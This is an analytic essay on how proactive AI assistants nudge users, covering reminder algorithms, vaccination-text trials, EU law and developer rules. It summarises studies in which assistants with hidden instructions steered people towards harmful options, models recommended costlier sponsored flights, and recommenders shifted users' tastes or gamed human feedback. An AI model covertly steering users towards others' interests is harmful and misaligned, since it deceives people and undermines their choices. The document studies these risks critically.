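A system can be designed to counter people's tendency to get used to messages, which may otherwise seem to protect them. The language-learning app Duolingo did this when it built a bandit algorithm to choose its daily practice reminders. It analysed about 200 million reminders from a 34-day period and confirmed that messages were especially persuasive when they were new to the learner. An ordinary bandit finds the best message and repeats it, so Duolingo's engineers made theirs lower the score of any reminder the learner had seen recently. They spaced repetitions using the same forgetting curve that the app uses for vocabulary.

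Most people who install Duolingo want to practise, so these reminders are probably welcome. But the same method would work for an unwelcome request. Habituation also affects useful prompts, so someone who has learned to ignore their assistant will miss those.

Muting is a stronger check because the company loses a way to reach the user. In *Is now a good time?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues describe a system that decided when Twitter should send notifications. They note that sending too many may lead people to disable notifications altogether, and in an experiment on Twitter their system kept more users coming back. This risk gives a company a reason to hold back, but only enough to keep people from leaving. The farewell experiments with companion chatbots showed that an appeal to curiosity can keep people in a conversation without making them want to quit.

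Even frequent muting would protect relatively few people. If one refusal in twenty leads the user to mute the assistant, the chance that the user agrees to the email request within ten prompts falls from 89 to about 78 percent. Users also lose more by muting a more useful assistant. Mills quotes Marijn Lanzing's view that people can't opt out of hypernudges "without quitting the service altogether". That is too strong for an assistant with separate settings for each kind of prompt, but it fits one with a single switch that turns off both the email request and the medication reminder.

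An assistant that changes its messages when they stop working makes it harder for people to learn its habits, as they might learn those of a pushy relative. People may do better to rely on habits of their own, as Jacob does. In the reply to critics, Saghai points out that self-control often comes from automatic habits, without conscious deliberation. A rule such as "I don't connect accounts when a message asks me to" works whatever the message's wording or timing, and the user doesn't have to detect any manipulation.

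This is the best of the three defences. The last row of the table stops at 50 percent because the remaining users never agree, however many prompts they get. But people can make such rules only for requests they anticipate. Someone who has never thought about whether an assistant should read their email has no rule for that request. The system may also have learned from many other people's refusals before it sends them their first message.

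### Taking no for an answer

When a user declines a prompt, the assistant can treat the refusal as an instruction that limits what it may do next, or as data about what will work. Suppose the user answers the six o'clock walking prompt with "not tonight". An assistant that takes this as an instruction sends no more walking prompts until tomorrow. One that takes it only as data notes that the reminder failed at six and tries again at eight, this time mentioning the user's streak.

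An assistant can learn from refusals without doing anything wrong. If someone declines every walk when it rains, an assistant that stops suggesting walks in the rain has used those refusals to bother them less. It becomes objectionable when the assistant uses a refusal to make a better attempt at the same request. An auditor could check for this by comparing what users receive after a clear no with what they receive after no answer. The assistant is treating the no as an instruction if it then makes fewer requests, and only as data if it makes just as many in different words.

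An instruction has to restrict which messages the system can choose, because subtracting something from the reward isn't enough. Suppose designers subtract half a walk from the reward whenever the system prompts again after a refusal. The system will still prompt again whenever it estimates the chance of a walk at above 50 percent, and in the bandit example it estimated 67 percent for guilt messages on low evenings. A refusal would then protect the user least on the evenings when they found it hardest to refuse.

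The Custom Rules in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) cover a dot's actions, and a similar rule could record what the user doesn't want the dot to suggest. Users could also ask an assistant to repeat a prompt. Someone who says, "Ask me twice, because my first answer is always no," has agreed to a second prompt but not a third.

Many refusals are less clear than "not tonight". A user who swipes a notification away may be busy, may not want to walk today or may never want to see such a message again. The assistant could reasonably treat one swipe as "not now" and several in a row as a reason to ask whether to stop, but only once, because asking every week would add another prompt.

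The instruction also has to cover the request however the assistant words it. A user who has refused to connect their email might later read, "I could have caught that price drop if I'd been able to see your receipts." This message is new and may be true, but it repeats the request they refused. But if the user asks why the assistant missed the price drop, it should tell them, because they raised the subject.

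## Where the comparison with a health nudge breaks down

Even an assistant that always accepts a refusal has chosen what to ask for. Its maker could reply that health services do the same, and that few people mind when a clinic texts them about a vaccine. Vaccination reminders are a good test of this reply because researchers have tried them on millions of people and published the exact wording of the messages.

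### What a vaccination text does

In November 2022 the American pharmacy chain CVS sent texts about a new booster to patients who had already had their first Covid vaccinations. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 3.66 million patients randomly assigned to one of eight sets of texts or to no text. The plainest set recommended the booster and added, "Your booster is waiting for you at CVS." CVS sent a second round a week later.

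Among patients who got no text, 5.09 percent had the booster at a CVS within 30 days. Texts from CVS raised this by 1.05 percentage points on average. After 90 days the difference was still 0.9 points, which suggests that the texts did more than bring forward appointments people would have made anyway.

The wording made little difference. The best and worst sets of messages were about a quarter of a point apart, and offering patients a free ride to the pharmacy added nothing. When the researchers showed the messages to 163 behavioural scientists, the typical forecast for each set was two to seven times too high.

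The most effective set was tailored. It suggested an appointment at the pharmacy where the patient was last vaccinated, on the same day of the week and at the same time: "Would Tuesday at 2:00 PM at 1 Main Street work?" This added 1.20 points, compared with 1.00 for the plain text. But it also told patients that many people find making a plan helpful, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the extra 0.2 points came from the personal details.

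Other trials also favour reminders, though results vary. *A guide to megastudies* describes one in which nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients got one of 22 texts about flu shots, or none, and every text raised vaccination rates compared with no text. In *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations on Adherence*, Patel, Fogel and colleagues (2022) tested texts on 2,000 employees of a health system that had a vaccination policy with a deadline. After two weeks the texts had raised compliance by 4.9 percentage points, but near the deadline the difference was no longer significant, so they seem mainly to have made people act sooner.

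These are small effects on a decision that takes a few minutes. CVS presumably earns money from vaccinating people, but it can earn that money only if patients do what the texts openly ask.

### Stated and hidden aims

A vaccination text has one aim, which every recipient can see. An assistant often has to work out what its user wants, and Meta tells Muse to infer even goals that users haven't stated. This can be considerate, as someone who keeps complaining about sleeping badly might welcome a suggestion to give up their late coffee. But users can't correct an inferred goal they don't know about, and they can't tell from a sensible-looking suggestion whether it serves that goal or someone else's.

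In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an assistant has a hidden objective. They gave each of 233 participants three invented problems, either about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem came with one option that suited the person in the story and three that would harm them, for instance through subscription fees that would eventually exceed their budget. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

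The assistants all ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's personality scores. One version tried to help. Another had secret instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option. It would get 100 points for success, 50 if the person preferred a different harmful option, and none if they preferred the best one. A third version had the same secret goal and a list of established manipulation techniques.

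With the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases after talking to either manipulative assistant, compared with 13 percent after talking to the helpful one. With purchases, the rate was about 60 percent for the manipulative assistants and either 28 or 36 percent for the helpful one (the figures in the paper's results section and summary differ). Adding the list of techniques made no significant difference. Between 76 and 87 percent of participants, depending on the group, considered the manipulative assistants helpful.

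Participants were choosing for a fictional person and had nothing at stake, so they may have been easier to sway than they would be with their own money. The researchers also told the assistants to steer people towards harm. The experiment therefore shows the effect a hidden objective can have, but not how common such objectives are in real assistants.

An auditor checking an assistant for manipulation would have to ask which option it was steering people towards and who benefited. Searching its messages for guilt, false urgency and similar tactics would not be enough, because the assistant without the list did as much damage as the one with it, and even the one with the list used guilt in only about 2 to 5 percent of its replies. That assistant was much more likely to make people feel good.

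*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of harmful and benign hidden aims. In the study, 1,035 people discussed everyday questions with GPT-4o, which had a hidden aim in some of the conversations. A harmful aim might be to encourage spending or dependence on the chatbot, and a benign one to point out cheaper alternatives or encourage people to seek support offline. The harmful aims moved people's beliefs about 10 points in the intended direction on a 100-point scale, while the benign ones had no detectable effect. Giving the assistant a profile of the person made no clear difference.

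Shen and colleagues suggest that the benign assistants had less room to change people's minds because many people already agreed with them. The result doesn't mean that bad advice is more persuasive than good advice. By the same reasoning, a company whose assistant changes users' minds a great deal should check whether it is moving them away from what they wanted.

### Suggestions that somebody pays for

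The researchers supplied the hidden aim in those experiments, but an advertiser could supply it outside the laboratory. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that by October the programme had reached 89 countries and was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

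OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that they are clearly labeled, and that advertisers can't see anyone's chats. During the test, OpenAI kept ads away from topics such as health and politics. By October it had guardrails meant to keep them out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). If these guardrails work, they rule out the chatbot version of Calo's doughnut text.

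The system that selects ads is separate from the one that writes replies, but it uses a language model to interpret the chat and nominate suitable ads, according to EconoTimes. Users would also have trouble keeping track of what else affects the choice. In February OpenAI listed the current topic, past chats and past interactions with ads as factors. In August Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that ads depended on the current conversation and not on past chats or memories. In October 404 Media found that advertisers could also upload lists of email addresses and phone numbers to reach particular users. OpenAI replied that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can aim ads at them, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026).

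A labelled ad beside an answer is like a poster in a doctor's waiting room. It may be annoying, but it is much less of a problem than a doctor who earns a commission on prescriptions. Keeping the ad separate is harder when the assistant writes first. If an assistant suggests two food deliveries to someone working through dinner, the suggestion is the whole message, so there is no separate answer to keep free of advertising. When its ad test began, OpenAI kept ads off Plus and Pro, the plans whose individual subscribers can now use dots. A company offering a free proactive assistant would have to find another way to pay for it or decide what a sponsored suggestion should look like.

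Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, examined what models do when nothing separates advice from advertising. They had 23 language models act as booking assistants and choose between two flights that were the same except that one was from a sponsor and cost nearly twice as much. The instructions suggested giving priority to sponsors but didn't require it. Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 percent.

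The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who sounded privileged (64 percent on average) than to those who sounded disadvantaged (49 percent). Wealthy users would presumably still prefer to pay half as much for an equal flight, even though the price gap matters less to them. When users asked to buy from a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about nine times in ten.

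No airline or AI company wrote these instructions, and newer models have since replaced the ones Wu and colleagues tested. The large differences between models suggest that developers can influence how much a model favours its user. But a user who gets a flight recommendation can't see the instructions or tell whose interests the model favours, and the experiments with sponsored books showed how often people follow such advice. A patient who gets a text from CVS about a booster at CVS can see that the company has an interest in the recommendation.

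### When the judge changes

Thaler and Sunstein's standard is that a nudge should leave people better off as judged by themselves. This is easy to apply to vaccination texts, because two rounds of texts a week apart will hardly change what someone wants from life, and it makes little difference whether the patient judges before or after. An assistant that writes to someone every day for years could change what they want, so their verdict might depend on when they give it. This could happen even if the assistant had no sponsors and pursued only the goals its user had stated.

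*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in software that picks posts or videos. A system designed to keep people engaged over a long period can succeed by finding what they like, or by changing what they like to something easier to supply. The paper calls such a change an induced preference shift.

In their model, a list of numbers *u* represents a person's tastes, and another list *x* represents an item. The value of the item to that person is the product *u* · *x*, which is high when the two lists match. If tastes change over time, the same series of items has at least two scores:

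score by current tastes = Σ *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ

score by original tastes = Σ *u*₀ · *x*ₜ

Here *u*ₜ stands for the person's tastes at step *t*, and *u*₀ for their tastes at the start. People's tastes also change without software, so Carroll and colleagues added a score based on the tastes a person would have developed by choosing from random selections. They call these shifts "natural" and use them to roughly approximate having no recommendation system. They then compared several systems on simulated users.

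| System | By current tastes | By original tastes | By "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a reward that counts all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned for engagement scored highest when judged by its users' current tastes, but it had no value when judged by their original tastes. If a company had asked those users whether they were satisfied, they would have said yes. Counting all three scores lowered the current-taste score by about 30 percent but produced far better results on the other two.

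The researchers designed the simulation so that a system would gain by changing people's tastes, and they say that real people are more complicated. So its figures show the incentive but don't measure how strongly real systems respond to it. The remedy can also penalise changes that people welcome, such as when someone asks an assistant to help them develop a taste for vegetables. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a system can tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones only by learning people's preferences about their own preferences.

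It might seem safer to let the original self decide, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that this can fail too. In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants to see more of them. Bob as he is now would rate the first one at −100, and after that he would rate each one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero and each rating comes from Bob as he is at the time, the total after *n* steps is:

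−100 + 100 × (*n* − 1) = 100 × (*n* − 2)

That is above zero from the third step on, so the system does best by converting him. If only the original Bob's ratings count, the system leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. Each either permits influence that most people would object to or is so cautious that it would often have the system do nothing.

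They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet. An assistant could give him the push he needs, but he would dislike living as a poet. So a person's original request can be a mistake, even though it is harder to manipulate than their later satisfaction.

An assistant could ask about both. After a year, it might show the user their first request, to walk more to have more energy, and ask whether they still want that. If their goal had changed, "I've found I like the quiet" would be a reassuring explanation, while "I can't bear to break my streak" would be a reason to drop the streak messages. A company could also copy CVS and send no prompts to a randomly chosen group for several months. If users who got prompts came to want quite different things from users who didn't, the company would know its assistant was changing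 people's goals and could ask them how they felt about it.

### Arranging options and giving advice

Carolyn arranges food, and CVS reminds people of an appointment they could make, but an assistant can also make arguments. A sound argument isn't really a nudge, because it would move even the perfectly rational Econs. If an assistant told an Econ that it would rain from seven, the Econ would go for a walk earlier too. Hausman and Welch's complaint about nudges doesn't cover rational persuasion either.

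An assistant can treat people better than a health programme does by answering a user's particular doubt as soon as they raise it. Patients who had doubts about the booster couldn't ask questions through the text messages. One of the eight sets of messages included a link to information and a pharmacist's phone number. It raised booster uptake slightly less than the others, though the differences were tiny.

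Advice depends on trust in a way that a food counter doesn't. Fruit at eye level is the same whoever put it there, but when an assistant recommends a flight, the user relies on it to have compared the alternatives fairly. A secret commission therefore makes the recommendation nearly worthless, even if every sentence in it is true. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, people switched to harmful options more often when deciding on purchases than when dealing with emotional problems. The researchers think this may be because people expect an AI system to be objective about products and prices.

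An assistant that can argue can answer every objection, including good ones. If a user writes that they are too tired to walk, it could reply that walking gives people energy, and if they mention a bad knee, it could suggest a flatter route. Each reply may be true and even helpful. CVS's reminder couldn't reply, so it never countered a patient's objections.

### Something people can object to together

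Critics of government nudging fear that it lets officials impose their will on citizens. Andreas Schmidt argued in *The Power to Nudge* (2017) that officials don't have this kind of power if nudging is suitably transparent and under democratic control. People who dislike a nudge can then campaign against it and vote for someone who will end it. Schmidt also argued that protecting people from control by others may require more public nudging, because companies already nudge people in ways that nobody controls, and public nudges can limit that power.

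Vaccination texts fit the first part of his argument fairly well. Researchers in Norway published the plan for a trial of flu-vaccination texts in advance, in *Effectiveness of Text Messaging Nudging to Increase Coverage of Influenza Vaccination*. Anyone who opposes texting older people about vaccines, or texting Polish and Ukrainian immigrants in their own languages, can see what the researchers intend and object.

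CVS is unelected, but Milkman and colleagues printed every text it sent, so people can object to those too. CVS developed the messages with a team of behavioural scientists. One set began, "This is a message from your Pharmacy Team at 1 Main Street," with the address changed to that of each patient's usual pharmacy. CVS sent it to almost half a million people, and it was among the three most effective sets. A patient might reasonably call it misleading, since the paper itself describes it as only "ostensibly" from the pharmacy team. But the recipients all got essentially the same words, and critics can quote them.

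If an assistant writes a new message for each user, its maker can dismiss a complaint about any one message as an isolated case. The effect of a single message is also much harder to measure. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points, like the one between the tailored and plain booster texts, researchers would need to send each message to roughly 230,000 people, which they can't do with a message that one person receives once.

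Critics would have to examine the company's instructions instead, as TIME's reporter did with Muse. But Schmidt's citizens can replace a policy as well as read it, whereas users who dislike Muse's instructions can only complain or leave.

### One injection and a whole life

Getting a booster is a single decision, and American health authorities recommended it for all adults who had finished their first course, so CVS didn't have to consider how it fitted into a patient's life. When an assistant prompts someone to go for a walk at six, the walk may compete with a child's bedtime, a deadline or a phone call to a lonely parent. If the assistant also makes suggestions about meals, money and friends, it will influence many choices that compete with one another.

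Even narrow nudges have side effects. The booster texts didn't mention flu, but they raised flu vaccinations by 0.34 points, presumably because people who went in for one injection got both. The researchers found this welcome surprise because they had planned to look at flu vaccinations. An assistant's side effects could appear in any part of a user's life. A trial that only counted steps for a month wouldn't show that users were seeing less of their friends.

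Knowing more about the user's life also helps an assistant time its prompts. A step-counting programme might send its reminder in the middle of a phone call, but an assistant that knows about the call can wait. The same knowledge lets the assistant weigh the user's goals against each other, which is more personal than reminding them of one. A user might want help to walk more but still prefer to decide for themselves whether a walk is more important than ringing their mother.

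### What a good friend has that an assistant lacks

A serious objection to all these contrasts is that a good friend also guesses what you want before you say it, argues with you, speaks to you in private, takes an interest in your whole life and gradually changes what you care about. She knows that teasing works on you better than lectures, and she waits until you've eaten to bring up your drinking. Coaches and doctors also time and tailor what they say. In most of these respects a friend is much more like an assistant than like CVS, and nobody thinks friends should send everyone the same message.

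In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein makes a related case for personalised AI tools that help people choose. He argues that these "choice engines" could save people money and time and protect their health. They could make up for missing information and for people's tendency to neglect their future selves. Because people value different things, a tool tailored to each person's values could serve them better than one nudge for everybody, provided they stay free to reject its advice. Sunstein also warns that self-interested companies could use such tools to exploit the same weaknesses, and that AI may have its own biases.

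Many people also have no wise friend on hand at six in the evening. The assistant is often competing for their attention with phone apps that encourage them to stay on the sofa. It could be worse than a friend and still be clearly better than those apps.

Carroll and colleagues also find some hope in the comparison with people. Nobody has a complete theory of how to help someone whose wishes change, yet people generally manage to help each other in ways they find acceptable. If so, an assistant may not need a general solution to the problem of Bob and Derek, but it would need the features that make a friend's influence acceptable. Affection is probably not the main one, since Janice's father presumably loved her too.

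A friend who recommends a flight rarely profits from the choice. An assistant can match this if its maker earns the same amount whatever the user chooses. A subscription comes closer to that than a commission does, but it still gives the company a reason to keep the user attached to the assistant.

A good friend also avoids some methods that would work. If she notices that you do whatever she asks when you feel guilty, she becomes more careful about making you feel guilty. A learning system will use guilt more often unless its designers rule out certain appeals, however well they work. The designers would have to do this before the system learned how well those appeals worked, because afterwards the company would know exactly how much it would lose by adopting each rule.

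You can also discount a friend's advice to leave your job if you know that she left hers and has told everyone to do the same ever since. Friends learn about each other at roughly the same rate, while an assistant may have a great deal of information about a user who knows almost nothing about it, and an update can change how it behaves overnight. A doctor may be a better comparison than a friend. Patients don't know much about their doctor's private life either, but they rely on the doctor's training, on professional duties and on having somewhere to complain if things go wrong. An assistant's maker could offer something similar by publishing what the assistant tends to recommend, announcing changes before they take effect and naming someone who has to answer complaints.

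Friends change each other's tastes all the time, and someone who takes up climbing because of a friend rarely feels manipulated. They could see what sort of person the friend was and roughly where the friendship might lead. Users can judge how far to let an assistant change them in the same way only if they can see what it is steering its users towards.

A good running coach is pleased when a client no longer needs reminding to run, and an assistant would need to treat that as success too. An assistant that counts only the walks people take after its prompts can't detect this, and might even count a user who has begun walking unprompted as a failure. It could instead send nothing on some randomly chosen days and count the walks the user takes on those days. If that number rose to match the days with prompts, the user would have formed a habit, and the assistant could stop prompting them to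 walk.

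## Laws, company rules and user controls

No law requires a company to stop sending walking reminders once a user has started walking without them. The laws that come closest to covering proactive prompts deal with seriously harmful manipulation, unfair selling and long chatbot sessions. Limits on these prompts therefore depend largely on the rules developers give their models and the settings users control.

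### The ban in the AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, dates the bans to 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5(1)(a), an AI system counts as manipulative only if it meets three conditions:

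1. **Technique.** It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. **Distortion.** The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
3. **Harm.** This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The technique must also cause the distortion and the harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

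The official explanation of the ban, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, mentions "nudging" people in ways that impair their autonomy. It covers techniques that people don't notice and those they notice but can't control or resist. So the ban could apply to open pressure like that of Janice's father if it came from an AI system. The part about resistance is close to Saghai's idea that people must be able to oppose an influence easily.

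The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban applies even when nobody intends the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. A company therefore can't defend its guilt messages by pointing out that no employee wrote them. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, gives a reason for covering unintended manipulation that fits the bandit algorithm well. A system can pick up manipulative techniques by itself, for instance when it learns to game the human feedback it trains on.

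The European Commission's guidelines allow some personalised persuasion. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that they distinguish personalised advertising and "lawful persuasion" from manipulation. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives personalised recommendations from transparent algorithms as an example of lawful persuasion. Tailoring becomes a problem when a system uses information about someone to exploit their weaknesses, to the point of significant harm. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission leaves the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

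Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but only if they materially distort behaviour and significant harm is likely. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Therapy under the EU AI Act* quotes the Commission's example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the people with mental disabilities it is supposed to support. The list does not include temporary distress. A user with long-term depression might count as disabled, but someone upset after a row with their sister would not, though the same message might work on both.

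### Why all five walking prompts escape the ban

| Version | A banned technique? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reminder | No | No |
| Calendar reminder | No | No |
| Learned wording | Arguable, if the user doesn't know why they got it | No |
| Guilt message | Probably | Not from one message |
| Café route | Probably, if the company hides the payment | No, only the price of a coffee |

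The Act bans only harmful manipulation, so it matters to the Commission that a walk is good for most people. In its guidelines, the Commission considers a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. It concludes that the ban doesn't cover the chatbot, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefit to health outweighs it. Bovens objected to subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters whether or not the viewers ended up healthier, but that objection isn't reflected in the Act, at least in this article. An influence can therefore be manipulative on every account philosophers have offered and still be legal under the article.

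Repeated over time, the guilt message could meet the threshold of significant harm. Arthur Cox lists factors for judging whether harm is significant, including how severe and lasting it is, how vulnerable the people are, and whether small effects add up. An assistant that tells a depressed user every few nights for a year that they are letting themselves down might well do significant psychological harm. Proving it would be difficult because someone would have to show that the messages, and not the depression, had caused the user's decline.

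The simplest versions may fall outside the Act. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reaching the last mile?* that a chatbot built purely from if-then rules doesn't count as AI under the Act. The calendar reminder could run on such rules.

### Six principles for a patient chatbot

Marsfeldt and colleagues, who are design researchers and lawyers, examined how European law would treat a chatbot that would answer stroke patients' questions, monitor their recovery and prompt them to follow medical advice. They wrote a pair of example messages for each of six principles to help designers tell when encouragement becomes manipulation. The table summarises the messages.

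| Principle | Nudge | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Offers hand exercises now or later | Says recovery will fail unless the patient starts now |
| Transparency | Explains that the exercises are part of the rehabilitation plan | Tells the patient to exercise without saying why |
| Truthfulness | Says a questionnaire will help to track recovery | Invents a claim that 90 percent of similar patients never skip |
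| Proportionality | Says medication supports recovery | Says medication rules out another stroke |
| Vulnerability | Offers a tired patient a shorter session | Says that skipping exercises means failing the family |
| The user's goals | Recalls the patient's own goal of walking daily | Demands 10,000 steps a day |

The pair of messages on vulnerability is the most useful for an assistant that can detect moods. Both messages respond to the patient's state, but one reduces the request while the other increases the pressure. The last pair closely resembles a prompt to go for a walk and shows how little the wording can differ.

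The table's caption goes too far in suggesting that most of the messages in the right-hand column would lead to exclusion under the AI Act. Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that the ban requires likely significant harm, and a curt "you should do your exercises now" is only rude. The claim that medication rules out another stroke is more likely to meet that test, because a patient who believes it might ignore the symptoms of one.

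Four legal scholars reviewed the analysis over three rounds, and a stroke clinician checked whether the results were plausible. Nobody tested the messages on patients. The six principles also leave a gap for systems that learn, because none of them covers how the assistant chose the message, which is what matters to Klenk. The learned wording meets all six if the streak is real, the purpose is clear and the user asked for help with walking.

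European rules on medical devices may affect such assistants more than the ban does. Marsfeldt and colleagues think that unsolicited advice alone doesn't turn a chatbot into a medical device, but that prompts become more likely to count as treatment support as they move from general reminders to managing an individual patient's behaviour. Makers of devices above the lowest risk class must provide clinical evidence and have an outside body review it. Few companies would want to do that for a walking assistant, so they have a reason to keep prompts general or avoid describing them as medical.

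### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law can cover more cases because it doesn't require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already bans hidden or misleading commercial influence, so the café route is the version with the clearest legal problem in Europe if the company conceals the payment.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements.

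Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers", whatever kind of business runs them. Its blacklist of ten practices includes fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026). An assistant that keeps asking a user to connect their email after they have said no could fall under the last of these. A regulator would have to decide whether a reworded request counts as a repeated attempt, which is harder to judge than a pop-up that reappears unchanged.

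Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the recent KIDS Act proposal are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the features include autoplay, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions, and that companies would mainly have to let users turn them off.

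The streak in the learned wording counts walks, which take people away from their phones. But if users have to keep the app to keep the streak, it also gives them a reason to stay with the service. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that, under the proposal, continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. Going for a walk is not such a decision, so a company might answer to regulators for using guilt to keep someone subscribed, but not for using it only to get them out of the house.

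It is also uncertain how the proposal would treat a user who feels low one evening. It would recognise vulnerability that comes from a "circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that anyone can become vulnerable through personal circumstances, not just through age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. But "such gravity" is a demanding test, and many evenings when people feel this way are ordinary ones that may not meet it. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog finds no such ban in the proposed article on advertising.

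### What developers tell their models

Some developers publish rules that go further than the law because they apply even when no harm results. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

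This test applies the publicity principle to a single conversation. It works well for the guilt message, because "I waited until you were low to say this" is uncomfortable to disclose. The constitution also bars businesses building on Claude from having it manipulate users against their interests, for instance with false urgency or threats.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Editions from 2025 prohibited the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis.

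Anthropic's passage is about how a model influences people, while OpenAI bases its guidance on faithfulness to human intent, which is about whose goals the model serves. The café route plainly fails a test of faithfulness, because the user asked for a walk and the route serves a café that paid to get a customer. The guilt message is harder to rule out that way, because the user did ask for help with walking. OpenAI would have to object to it on grounds of agency or care.

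Both documents guide a model, but a separate program may choose which of the model's messages to send. Even if the model follows its rules, the user may still get the most reproachful message on their worst evening. A person at the company would have to apply the disclosure test to the program's choice as well.

A model may also misjudge its own influence. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on approval usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. Rules also have to withstand the deployer's instructions. In Wu and colleagues' test, models from both developers sometimes favoured the sponsor's flight.

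### Reminders to take a break

Some laws require chatbots to nudge users. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a notice that the user isn't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, before either law took effect.

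A reminder of this kind is an easy nudge to defend because it is open about its purpose, everyone in the same position gets it, and users can ignore it. But three hours is a long time, given that the companion chatbots in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments kept people talking when they tried to leave after 15 minutes. A proactive assistant could also send a dozen short messages a day for years without starting a three-hour conversation.

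There is little direct evidence on whether break reminders work. The nearest test is of warnings about chatbot replies. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that checks each reply for problems such as flattery, overconfidence or invented facts, normally using a model from a rival company. It puts a small flag under a doubtful reply. Forty-five frequent chatbot users ran the extension for two weeks. It only recorded problems in the first week, then showed the flags in the second.

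Nearly all the participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, and overall they rated two-thirds of the flags they reviewed helpful. Their estimate of how often chatbots are right fell slightly. They reported checking and questioning answers about as often as before, or slightly less often, but the two surveys asked about different periods and the study had no comparison group without the extension.

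The flags also appeared under about 44 percent of replies in the second week, and people tend to stop noticing warnings they see that often. A break reminder every three hours avoids this problem, and taking a break is simpler than checking a source. The reminder may work better, but a company that has added one shouldn't assume it has changed how long people stay.

### Limits that users set

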